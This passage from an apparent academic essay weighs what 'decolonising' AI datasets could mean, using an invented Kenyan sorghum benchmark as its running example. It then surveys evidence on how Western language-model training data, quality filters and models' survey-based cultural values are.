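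Other disagreements are about facts. If a grower recommends a dose of pesticide that poisons people, any reasonable answer key would mark that answer wrong. If the growers sow when a certain tree flowers while the manual gives a date, someone could compare the harvests. Decentring is most persuasive when the old key has implicitly settled a question of purpose, and least so when it would protect a factual claim from being checked.

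On this view, the project succeeds if an answer can be right by a standard that the growers use, and the manual's claims have to be justified like those of any other source. It fails if it only replaces one authority with another, as it would if the university swapped its European manuals for a handbook from the ministry in Nairobi but kept the same categories and the same single right answer. Siddiqui (2025), in *When Decolonisation turns Inward*, uses the term "re-colonisation" for the equivalent in Indian education, where reformers may replace a Western canon with an Indian one without asking why there must be a canon.

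*AgriEval* (2025) is a benchmark for Chinese farming, so its reference point is non-Western. Its developers built it under expert guidance, with six main categories and 29 subcategories. A Chinese farmer would probably find it more relevant than a test about Iowa, but moving the reference point to China doesn't by itself give farmers more say over the right answers.

### Changing who commissions the dataset

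On the engagement view, the first question is why the university wants a benchmark at all. The cooperative might not have asked for one. Its members might rather know what traders are paying in the next town, or whether a chatbot favours one company's seed. If they commissioned the dataset, they could choose its purpose as well as its contents, and refuse to let anyone publish it.

Refusal makes the difference from the additive view very plain. Suppose the cooperative speaks for everyone who supplied the 2,500 local questions, and it withdraws them all. The local share drops from 20.8% to zero. By the additive standard the project has collapsed, whereas by the engagement standard it may have succeeded, because the people it concerned had the power to stop it and used it. (They might still regret the decision if the resulting models give them bad advice.)

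The effort fails if the university consults the growers through workshops but changes nothing that matters. Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's term "powerlessness" for participation without authority. They apply it to data workers, users and AI researchers, but it would fit these growers just as well. Mollema repeats a warning from Abeba Birhane and colleagues that industry can co-opt participation, and that participation can't replace democratic decisions. A cooperative isn't automatically democratic either, because its committee may not speak for the landless labourers who do the weeding.

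### Removing borders

Disenclosure would require more than any of this. Epistemically, the benchmark might include several answer keys so that readers could see where they differ. Mollema quotes Mbembe's hope that people will learn to see "from several worlds at a time". Politically, growers would share control of the dataset and of the models that developers improve with it. Ecologically, disenclosure would extend to the minerals, electricity and water used for those models. De Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor's *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* reports protests in Chile and Uruguay in 2023 over data centres that might take water needed for drinking and agriculture.

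Success would therefore require changes to ownership, supply chains and the answer key together, which no university could achieve with one benchmark. Mollema accepts this, and thinks that local efforts not aligned with a global anticolonial movement are "doomed". That seems too strong, because the family choosing between two kinds of sorghum would benefit from a better answer key even if nobody reformed cobalt mining.

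Disenclosure is also hard to reconcile with refusal. A cooperative that withholds its knowledge is putting up a border. Mollema objects to oppressive borders, so this one might be acceptable, but the university would need a way to tell which borders are oppressive, and disenclosure doesn't provide one. Mollema leaves the practical side to future work and says that new concepts should be discarded if they don't help people think and intervene. By that test, disenclosure is useful for noticing what a dataset project has ignored, but much less useful for deciding what to do.

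### Debiasing, diversifying, translating and localising

Developers already have names for several ways of improving a dataset, and it would be confusing to call them all decolonising.

Debiasing means removing a systematic error, which requires a standard to measure the error against. Suppose a model gives worse fertiliser advice when the farmer in the question is a woman. Developers can adjust the training data until the gap closes, but the manuals remain the standard for good advice. Mollema dismisses bias correction as a technological "band-aid" for a social problem. But a woman who now gets the same advice as her brother is better off, and she may not care whether the change was structural.

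Diversifying means widening the range of sources, as the university did with its 2,000 questions. Translating puts the same questions into another language. According to Branford and Kraft, the better-known benchmarks for languages with little data usually started as English ones. Translating a question about when to sow winter wheat into Swahili does not make it useful to a sorghum grower. Localising goes further and changes the content to suit the place, with local crops, planting dates and approved pesticides.

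A project in India shows that data can be heavily localised without anyone handing over control. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot from the development organisation Digital Green that answers farmers' questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The team used 11,966 expert-checked question-and-answer pairs, about as many as in the invented dataset, and tested models on crops and questions from the Indian state of Bihar. The questions came from farmers. Four specialists with five to ten years' experience in extension work, non-governmental organisations or farmer training corrected the answers and added local planting calendars and pesticide formulations, because advice that is right for rice in Bihar can be wrong in western Kenya.

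The localising worked, at least by the project's own standard. Software broke the experts' answers into single facts, such as how much urea to apply and when. After training on these, a small commercial model gave 50.3% of the facts it should have, up from 26.2%.

When reviewers disagreed, for example over conflicting regional practices, a senior agronomist decided. The team also generated extra training facts by machine, scored each one partly on how well it matched authoritative sources, and dropped those that scored too low. If organic and chemical methods were both legitimate, though, reviewers recorded both, and the paper attributes much of the variation in advice about farming practice to real regional differences rather than mistakes. This is a modest move towards decentring, but the engagement with farmers was limited because specialists settled the answers to their questions.

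None of this is a criticism of the advice. A wrong dose can ruin a crop or injure someone, and reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses. A farmer might reasonably prefer this system to one that the neighbours control but that gets doses wrong.

De Souza and colleagues discuss Nanjala Nyabola's account of the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project, which translated the main terms of digital rights from English into Swahili so that people and local organisations could argue for their rights more independently. Translating a benchmark lets developers test a model in another language, but Nyabola's project used translation to help Swahili speakers challenge the people who build and regulate such systems. Only the second use has something to do with decolonising, though both may involve much the same work, such as finding a Swahili word for "data".

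### Is "decolonising data" only a metaphor?

A well-known objection would rule out most of these projects. Tuck and Yang (2012) argue in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* that decolonisation means "the repatriation of Indigenous land and life". They were writing about American education, where conference speakers had begun to talk of decolonising schools, methods and students' thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous people. They do not object to improving schools, but they think that calling this decolonisation lets people feel they have dealt with stolen land while keeping it.

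Tuck and Yang's argument depends on a distinction between kinds of colonialism. Some colonisers mainly extract goods and labour and send the profits home, while settlers stay, claim the land as their own and replace its laws with theirs. Tuck and Yang argue that decolonisation in a settler state such as the United States has to include giving back all of the land, and "not just symbolically".

Tuck and Yang list several "moves to innocence", ways settlers relieve their guilt without giving anything up. One is colonial equivocation, which treats every struggle against oppression as decolonisation and so avoids asking who is living on whose land. Another is to free one's mind and assume the rest will follow. A university that re-sorted its farming questions and announced that it had decolonised agriculture would be doing both. Tuck and Yang also call the casual inclusion of decolonial language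 "a form of enclosure", which is almost the opposite of what Mollema hopes for.

They concede that teaching people to recognise and criticise settler colonialism is "not unimportant work", and that decolonisation takes different forms in different places. Where colonisers came mainly to extract wealth, it could mean that the formerly colonised seize imperial wealth. Kenya had both extractive and settler colonialism. British settlers took farmland in the highlands, and some of it is still disputed. But neither concession helps the university much, because its benchmark returns no land and transfers wealth only if the growers come to own something valuable.

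One reply to Tuck and Yang is that they have no exclusive claim to the word "decolonisation". For most of the twentieth century it usually meant the end of foreign rule, which often left the land with whoever already held it. By the 1980s, as Mollema notes, Ngũgĩ was helping to popularise decolonisation as a matter of culture, language and self-worth. The reply is correct about the word, but the worry remains that people who use "decolonise" in an undemanding sense can get credit that only a more demanding sense would justify.

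De Souza and colleagues answer differently. They agree with Tuck and Yang that decolonisation is not a metaphor and should be unsettling, and they use the word to mean a struggle against a data economy that treats people as resources and plunders land for minerals. This is a good defence of campaigns over wages, water and mines, but not of a team that has only added some rows to a dataset.

### The decolonial bandwagon

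Some scholars also worry that the word has become fashionable. Moosavi (2020), in *The decolonial bandwagon and the dangers of intellectual decolonisation*, argues that scholars in rich countries often discuss decolonisation while ignoring decolonial scholars from poorer ones, which Moosavi calls "decolonisation without decolonising". Moosavi also warns against tokenism, nativism, treating decolonisation as a simple task, and writing about the Global South as though it were all alike. A dataset project could make all of these mistakes by commissioning 2,000 "African" questions and then calling its dataset decolonised. Abu Moghli and Kadiwal, in *Decolonising the curriculum beyond the surge*, similarly fear that "decolonisation" is becoming a buzz term without political content in British universities.

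Engineers now use the word "decolonising" too. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that colonial governments ruled partly through language, and that speech software which favours colonial languages can extend that rule into digital systems. Whether or not this is right, it is a claim about how power works, so the fashionable word in the title doesn't show that the paper is just following a trend.

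The popularity of decolonisation doesn't make it wrong. Moosavi (2025), in *The false promise of decolonial research*, warns that work claiming to be decolonial may reinforce coloniality, but wants to redeem such research rather than abandon it. *Done with decolonisation?* (2026) defends the concept, provided that people clarify what they mean by it, and acknowledges that some versions provide cover for reactionary agendas. For datasets, clarity would solve much of the problem. A team could say that it had added 2,000 questions, or that growers now controlled the answer key, and readers could decide what to call it.

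### Does the additive view deserve the name?

The 2,000 questions alone are better described as "diversifying" a dataset than "decolonising" it, because the same people still decide what a good question is and which answer is right. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) similarly argues against concentrating on "adding more data" for languages. It calls for datasets that communities govern, different measures of success and a share of the economic value for the people whose languages are used. Those demands are much closer to decentring and engagement.

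The fuller additive view of Mohamed and colleagues has a better claim to be called decolonising. Suppose the university keeps every textbook but also accepts the growers' ways of checking an answer. If the growers' answer can ever count as right when the manual disagrees, the project has changed who has authority over knowledge, which is part of what structural decolonisation is supposed to change. It has also kept the dosage tables, and it avoids Táíwò's complaint about people who throw out good ideas because of where they came from.

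Tuck and Yang would presumably still call this enclosure, since the university owns the dataset and decides whom to let in. They would have a point about ownership, but that is a reason to add engagement to the additive view, and a second standard of correctness still has some value.

Whether a project decolonises a dataset is also a separate question from whether it is worth doing. Digital Green's advice could help many farmers without decolonising anything, and a cooperative could win full control of a benchmark that nobody uses. Additive projects also appeal to funders because they are easy to check. A funder can confirm a local share of 20.8% from a spreadsheet, but finding out whether the growers could really have refused means going to western Kenya and asking them.

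## How Western training data are

Nobody can tell how much a project has changed a dataset without knowing how Western the data were originally. People may call training data Western because of their language, origin, topics, or the standard of quality developers used to select them. These often go together, but not always. A Nigerian newspaper may be in English, for instance, but its origin and most of its topics are Nigerian. An American article about baseball would still be Western in origin and topic if software translated it into Swahili.

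### Language

English usually has by far the largest share of training data. *MrBERT* (2026) gives token counts for the data used to train a family of multilingual models. English accounts for 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%, followed by Spanish with 8.6% and German and French with a little under 3% each. All 35 languages in the data are European, but a European language can still have a small share. Welsh has 946 million tokens, about one for every 4,400 in English.

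*TokEval* (2026) describes a data mix that deliberately imitates the imbalance of real datasets. English web pages make up 36.9% of it, 30 other languages share 33.4%, and the rest is mathematics and code. Russian alone makes up more than half of the multilingual part, while Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers, makes up 0.1% of the whole mix. These shares are measured in bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter normally takes two and a Tamil letter takes three, so the figures somewhat overstate Russian's share of the text and also overstate Tamil's.

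Chinese developers' training data can also favour European languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese open model Ling 2.0, reports that languages other than Chinese and English make up 4% of the training data. About half of that 4% is in Romance languages such as Spanish and French. The 18 languages that the developers list include 14 European languages, along with Vietnamese, Thai, Korean and Indonesian, but not Hindi, Arabic or Swahili.

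The training data of some older models were even more heavily English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites English shares of about 93% for GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2 (both 2023).

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a larger collection, with 193 languages and about 8 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. It still covers only 2.5% of the world's languages. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) present a successor produced by five European universities, a European company and the Common Crawl Foundation.

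Token counts are easy to get wrong. Datasets overlap, so adding up their totals counts some text twice. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two collections of Arabic web text, C4 and CulturaX, share over 9 billion tokens of near-duplicate text. Writers also confuse pages with tokens. Ziems and colleagues report that mC4, a Google collection in 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, but the Javanese figure is almost certainly a number of pages. According to *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020), mC4 includes only languages with at least 10,000 pages, and only pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more, so even the smallest language must have about 6 million characters. If that came to 600,000 tokens, each token would average ten characters, which is much longer than usual. *mT5* also lists Somali with 0.9 million pages and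 1.4 billion tokens, so Javanese probably has hundreds of millions of tokens.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* compares the everyday strength of 7,613 languages with their online presence. The score for everyday strength combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard rating of how well a language is surviving from one generation to the next. The score for online presence combines Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the datasets and models shared on Hugging Face, and a catalogue of language archives. Javanese has very little text online despite having more than 69 million speakers, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence for its roughly 320,000 speakers.

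The paper labels about 2,000 languages, or 27%, "Invisible Giants" because they are strong in daily life and weak online. Only 6% are weak in daily life and strong online. The label is misleading. The paper describes Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, but a language only has to score above a dividing line to qualify, and most of the world's languages are small. The paper puts this line at the median, yet 60% of languages fall in the two groups with high everyday strength, and at most half can be above the median. Perhaps the paper used the average score instead. The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic doesn't depend on which was used.

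The paper attributes the pattern to colonial hierarchies because the neglected languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas. But these places are also mostly poorer, fewer people there have been online for long, and many of the languages are spoken more than written. Iceland was under Danish rule until the twentieth century, and now has a rich state that supports its language. Indonesia chose Indonesian, not Javanese, as its national language. Colonial history may well explain part of the gap, but showing this would require comparing it with income, internet access and government policy. The paper acknowledges that a single snapshot cannot establish the cause.

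### Giving a small language more weight

Developers can train on a language more often than its share of the text would suggest. The usual method sets the share of language $i$ at

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,a}},$$

in which $n_i$ is the amount of text in that language and $a$ is a number that developers choose, normally between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1, every language keeps its natural share. If $a$ is 0, all languages get the same share.

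Suppose a mix has 1 trillion tokens of English and 100 million of one small language, which is 0.01% of the total. With $a=0.3$, English counts for $(10^{12})^{0.3}\approx 3{,}981$ and the small language for $(10^{8})^{0.3}\approx 251$. The small language's share rises to

$$\frac{251}{3{,}981+251}\approx 5.9\%.$$

In a training run of a trillion tokens, 5.9% is about 59 billion. Only 100 million different tokens are available, so the model would go through the same text about 590 times. Other values of $a$ give very different results:

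| Value of $a$ | Share of the small language | Passes through its text in a trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 5.9% | 590 |
| 0.2 | 13.7% | 1,370 |
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 |

Earlier multilingual models had set the sampling exponent at 0.7, 0.3 or 0.2. Xue and colleagues tried all three and chose 0.3 as a reasonable compromise, which reduced English to 5.67% of training across their 101 languages. They call the choice "a zero-sum game", because a model may overfit a small language if developers repeat it too often (roughly, memorise its text instead of learning from it), and it learns a large language less well if they cut it too far. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares natural and reweighted mixes within a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, so extra text for one language reduces another's share.

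Hundreds of passes are far more than developers now consider useful. *Olmo 3*, for example, repeats its best English web pages at most seven times, because the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly. At seven passes, the small language would supply 700 million tokens, or 0.07% of the run.

Reweighting can help a model learn vocabulary and grammar that would otherwise be rare in its training, but it adds no new knowledge. If the 100 million tokens contain nothing about sorghum, training on them 590 times won't teach the model about it.

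### Place of origin

Machine translation is another way to get more text in a language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from the same sample of 155 million English documents. It is the largest open training set so far for many of the less-resourced European languages. Because all the text comes from English, the collection is less diverse than its number of languages suggests. A model could learn a language from it without learning anything that people originally wrote in that language.

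English text comes from all over the world, but not evenly. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites, which describe the sites' owners. Software found a country for 63% of the sites. Most of these were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and India came third. Ziems and colleagues say that an active minority of users writes most of the web, and that these users are disproportionately WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They also report that C4, a well-known collection of English text, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

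Spelling gives a rough idea of whose English is in training data. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted them in six open training sets. The American share of spellings was 73% on Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, it was between 61% and 75%. For longer passages, they checked how often runs of two to five words appear in American and British books. This method correctly distinguished American from British news 93% of the time, and it classified between 72% and 80% of each set as American English. In 21 public datasets for tuning models after their initial training, 76% of 28.9 million matches were American.

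These figures are compared with an even split between American and British spellings, which is not an obvious standard of fairness. There are about five Americans for every Briton, so on population alone the American share should be above 80%. But many people in India, Nigeria and Australia also learn British conventions, and if they are counted, American English is probably overrepresented. The count also treats "-ize" as American, although some British publishers use it. Spelling is also an imperfect guide to where a writer is from, since a Kenyan who leaves the spell-checker on its default setting may write "color".

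### Topic

A Western topic is harder to define, because most subjects don't belong to any one place. But researchers can see which subjects developers separate and which they prefer. *Olmo 3* sorts web pages into 24 topics. Software, software development, and electronics and hardware each have their own topic, but farming does not. If somebody translated the cooperative's sorghum page into English, it would have to go under a topic such as "Food and Dining", "Industrial" or "Home and Hobbies".

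Like other developers, the team used the test scores of small trial models to set the balance between topics. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. They did something similar across sources. They used their 137 billion tokens of program code about three times, for a total of 409 billion, and their mathematical web pages more than four times. They used 4.51 trillion of their 8.14 trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

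This shows a lean towards technical subjects more than towards the West, since algebra would be just as prominent in a dataset designed in Baghdad.

Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the final mix. Encyclopedias have had much more influence as a standard for choosing other documents than as training text.

### The standard of quality

Crude rules filter out most of the discarded web pages before any classifier is used. *Olmo 3* describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion pages. Rules about length removed about 40% of them, rules about symbols and letters 22%, and rules about repetition 12.5%. The English filter removed only 2.4%.

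The English-language filter ran only after earlier rules had removed nearly four-fifths of the pages. For FineWeb2, a detector classified roughly 60% of Common Crawl as non-English. If the earlier rules had removed the same share of pages in every language, about 30 billion non-English pages should have been left for the filter to remove, but it removed only 6.2 billion. The rules about length, symbols and repetition therefore seem to have removed a much larger share of pages in other languages than in English, although none of them refers to language.

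Applying all the rules left 38.7 billion pages, and removing duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion. The team used a quality classifier only after these steps, discarding the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion pages, about one in 80 of the original collection.

Developers train a typical quality classifier like this:

1. They choose a set of positive examples, such as Wikipedia articles or pages to which Wikipedia links.
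2. They take negative examples, usually an ordinary sample of the web.
3. Software turns each document into numbers, for instance by counting how often each word occurs.
4. It then adjusts a weight for each word until the scores separate the two sets as well as possible.
5. Developers run the classifier over the whole crawl and decide which scores are good enough.

In a simple version, the score of a document is

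$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_j w_j x_j\right)}},$$

in which $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A word gets a positive weight if it helps to pick out the positive examples. Suppose $b$ is zero and the weights are 1.2 for "university", 0.8 for "published", −0.2 for "rain" and −0.6 for "sack". A page that contains the first two words once each scores 0.88, and a page that contains the last two scores 0.31. If the cut-off is 0.5, the first stays and the second goes, even if both give the same correct date for planting sorghum. The classifier has no information about whether a page is true or useful. It has only the difference between two piles of text, and somebody chose the piles.

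Lucy and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by running ten filters on one page from each of their websites. Five filters scored quality with a trained model, one applied a set of rules, and four detected English. Four of the five quality models were classifiers that shared the same negative examples and differed only in their positive ones. News sites scored well when the positives included pages that people had linked to on Reddit or Wikipedia, and science and entertainment sites scored well when they included Wikipedia itself. The classifier whose positives came only from Wikipedia, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, removed 22% of those from cleaning services. Another, whose positives mixed Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, removed a third of home inspectors' pages. These filters may be quite good at finding text that resembles an encyclopedia, but they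 can also remove knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, presumably including some of what home inspectors know about damp.

Some of the results go against the usual criticism. The researchers had expected polished text from organisations to score higher than personal websites, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored lower, though the effect was small. The researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. For the quality classifiers, topic generally affected scores more than region did.

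Geography had a clearer effect on the filters that are only supposed to detect English. One of these was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This was partly because many East Asian sites in the sample were product catalogues. But pages from Asia still got the lowest scores from every English detector after the researchers allowed for topic and length. Some of these pages were partly in another language, and others contained names that the software did not recognise as English, so a filter can remove an Asian business's page even when it is written in English.

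Newer classifiers often score how educational a page is. For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues built one that covers 35 European languages. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in computing, English, physics and mathematics scored 511 English documents from 0 to 5, with three people reading each. Software translated the documents into the other languages. The team then tested which language models most closely matched the human scores, using English instructions. They used the three best models to score millions of web pages and trained a small classifier to reproduce their scores.

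The result kept more text than FineWeb2's rules and produced better models. But the human scores for Lithuanian are for translated English documents. Agreement with them shows that a model gives a Lithuanian version the same score as the original, not that Lithuanian readers would have chosen the same documents or used educational value as the criterion.

The positive examples for *Olmo 3* come instead from collections of instructions and conversations with chatbots, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These examples favour pages that explain things to a stranger, though it is debatable whether that is a Western standard.

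Filters can also disadvantage people within the West. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English training sets for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Software classed between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general collections as African American Language, and 0.0009% in one that developers had filtered for educational value. Of the 16 filters the researchers tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

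The second finding is less secure than it sounds. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents the software had picked out from C4 and found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Among documents with the highest confidence scores, the figure was only 23%, because many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The test of the filters used text from another collection, but it relied on the same software and took only documents with high confidence scores. Some of the filters may therefore have been correctly rejecting lists.

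Two of the three filters that did not disfavour African American Language had Wikipedia among their positive examples, although Ziems and colleagues argue that filters based on Wikipedia mainly preserve standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. Knowing a classifier's positive examples is useful, but someone still has to run it to see what it removes.

These filters measure how close a text is to a few kinds of writing. "Mainstream" describes that standard better than "Western" does, because the filters also reject African American speech and text from cleaning companies in Ohio. Writing from outside the West may be further from the mainstream on average, but language detection and the rules that run before it seem to exclude more of that writing than the quality classifiers do.

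### What closed laboratories do not disclose

All these measurements depend on developers who published their data or described their filters in detail. The companies behind the best-known models mostly do neither. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data of GPT-4o, or even of the open-weight Llama 3. Lucy and colleagues found that descriptions of filtering were sometimes missing or too vague for others to reproduce the filtering. According to Ali and colleagues, leading laboratories do much of the research on choosing data and tend to keep their best methods secret.

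Outsiders therefore generally can't learn what share of these models' training data is in each language, which sources the developers licensed, what they used as positive examples, or how often they repeated each source. The open datasets may be a fair guide, since Deas and colleagues included several that imitate commercial ones. But a company could have bought fifty years of Kenyan newspapers, and outsiders could perhaps tell only from how its model answers questions about Kenya.

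## How Western models' answers are, and what tests can show

Anyone can question a chatbot, even if the company behind it keeps the training data secret. To find out how Western a model is, researchers usually give it a survey that people in many countries have already taken, then see which countries' answers are most similar to the model's. Many use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and trust over four decades.

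### Which country is a model nearest to?

Suppose 80% of people in country A answer yes to a yes-or-no survey question, and 40% of people in country B do. A model that answers yes 90% of the time is 10 percentage points from A and 50 from B, so it is closer to A. If listing "no" before "yes" lowers the model's share of yes answers to 50%, the same model is 30 points from A and 10 from B, so it is now closer to B on the same question. Averaging the two results gives 70%, which is closer to A again, but a researcher who tried only one order would not see that the result depends on it.

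Real studies use more questions, and many summarise the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. Answers to ten survey questions are enough to place a country or a model on the map.

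*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which nationality to answer as brought their answers closer to those of real people for 71–81% of countries, but didn't remove the lean entirely. Those models are now several generations old.

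### How WEIRD models are, and whether it matters

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, scored five models on each letter of WEIRD separately. They put the survey's questions to each model many times and measured how closely its spread of answers matched the spread in each country. They then ranked the countries by similarity to the model, and ranked them again by a measure such as average years of schooling or political rights. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

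$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

in which $C$ is the number of pairs of countries that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings score about 0 and identical ones score 1. GPT-3.5's score of 0.42 for democracy means that the rankings agreed on about 71% of pairs.

| Model | Western | Democratic | Answers violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Answers violating the Southeast Asian declaration |
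|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

All five models leaned moderately towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, leaned least. Researchers applied the same measure to the people studied in papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Those papers scored 0.46 for Western and 0.51 for democratic, making them more WEIRD than the models.

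A WEIRD answer can be a good one. GPT-3.5 said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, as did 91% of people surveyed in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues therefore had three language models judge whether each answer violated an article of a human-rights charter, and counted a violation if at least two agreed. They report that less WEIRD models give more varied answers but more often give answers that violate human rights.

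Their figures support this only weakly. BLOOM did worst under the Universal Declaration, but Qwen, which is almost as far from WEIRD values, did about as well as GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model. GPT-3.5 did worst of all under the Southeast Asian declaration. The judges also flagged a model for answering "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are kept from running in a country's elections. That answer may be accurate, and it violates nobody's rights. The judges matched human decisions on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but a judge that never found any violation would have scored about 86% if violations were as common in the sample as in the full results.

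The worry behind the trade-off is still reasonable. BLOOM and Llama-3 both gave answers agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". A developer who tried to match majority opinion in every country would have to reproduce some opinions like this. Few decolonial writers ask for that, and the majority view in a survey can be as oppressive to a local minority as a foreign textbook.

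### What more recent models do

Naming a country now has a large effect. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well four models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, could describe 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, repeated every question ten times, and plotted the averages on a version of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The error for a country was the straight-line distance

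$$d=\sqrt{(x_m-x_c)^2+(y_m-y_c)^2}$$

between the model's point $m$ and the country's latest survey point $c$.

When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Guessing the world average every time would have been more accurate, because the average country is only 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models' default answers therefore don't describe the average of humanity. Naming the country in the prompt cut the error by roughly two-thirds, to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

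Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and the largest shift came from Qwen, a Chinese model. The models were most accurate on Iran and least accurate on Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for places in East and Southeast Asia. Their placements of countries were also four and a half to seven years out of date on average. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only 45% to 68% of the change. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases.

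A model that can predict what Nigerians would say may still give a Nigerian unsuitable advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a test of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas across ten countries, with 840 responses. Compared with each country's survey answers, the advice was too individualist by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria. This individualist bias was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and the roles of men and women. For Japan, the models apparently overadjusted for culture. Their advice was not individualist enough, and it fit a traditional stereotype of Japan better than Japanese people's current survey answers.

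### Whether the results hold up

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that most of these studies make: that a model's answers don't depend on the format, that its answers on a few topics predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can make it answer like people in a particular country. They used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

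To test whether the format of a question affects a model's answers, the researchers took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked the model for the words of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between countries was 0.114, and these trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The invented example of a model that switched from country A to country B is therefore plausible.

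The researchers also tested the models less directly by having them compare job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Describing the model as a careers adviser or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager also changed their preferences on three.

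Leaving out an option can also change a test's result. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking when they made the model choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison among 11 countries.

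The researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only some of the six. With one or two dimensions, the results were close to chance for both the human answers and the models' answers, which is a reason to distrust short surveys of either.

They told models to answer as people from a given country, then measured the distance between the models' answers and those people's own. With a standard prompt, this was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's people and another's. With a prompt optimised by software, it was still 1.94 times. On this measure, people from another country would, on average, be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as its people.

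The 2025 result seems hard to reconcile with the accuracy Daryani and colleagues found a year later, but their models were newer and their test was different. Suppose 60% of people in a country answer yes to a question. A model that has to give one answer will answer yes, which counts as 100%, so it is 40 points off even if its estimate of the country is exact. A neighbouring country where 50% answer yes differs from the first by only 10 points. A real citizen taking the same test would probably do as badly as the model. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages. They also compared positions on a map, where errors on separate questions can cancel out. The 2025 result is still a good warning about single answers, but it no longer shows that prompts can't steer a model towards a country's views.

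A larger check on the map itself produced mixed results. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, which varied the tone and the description of the person answering. They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

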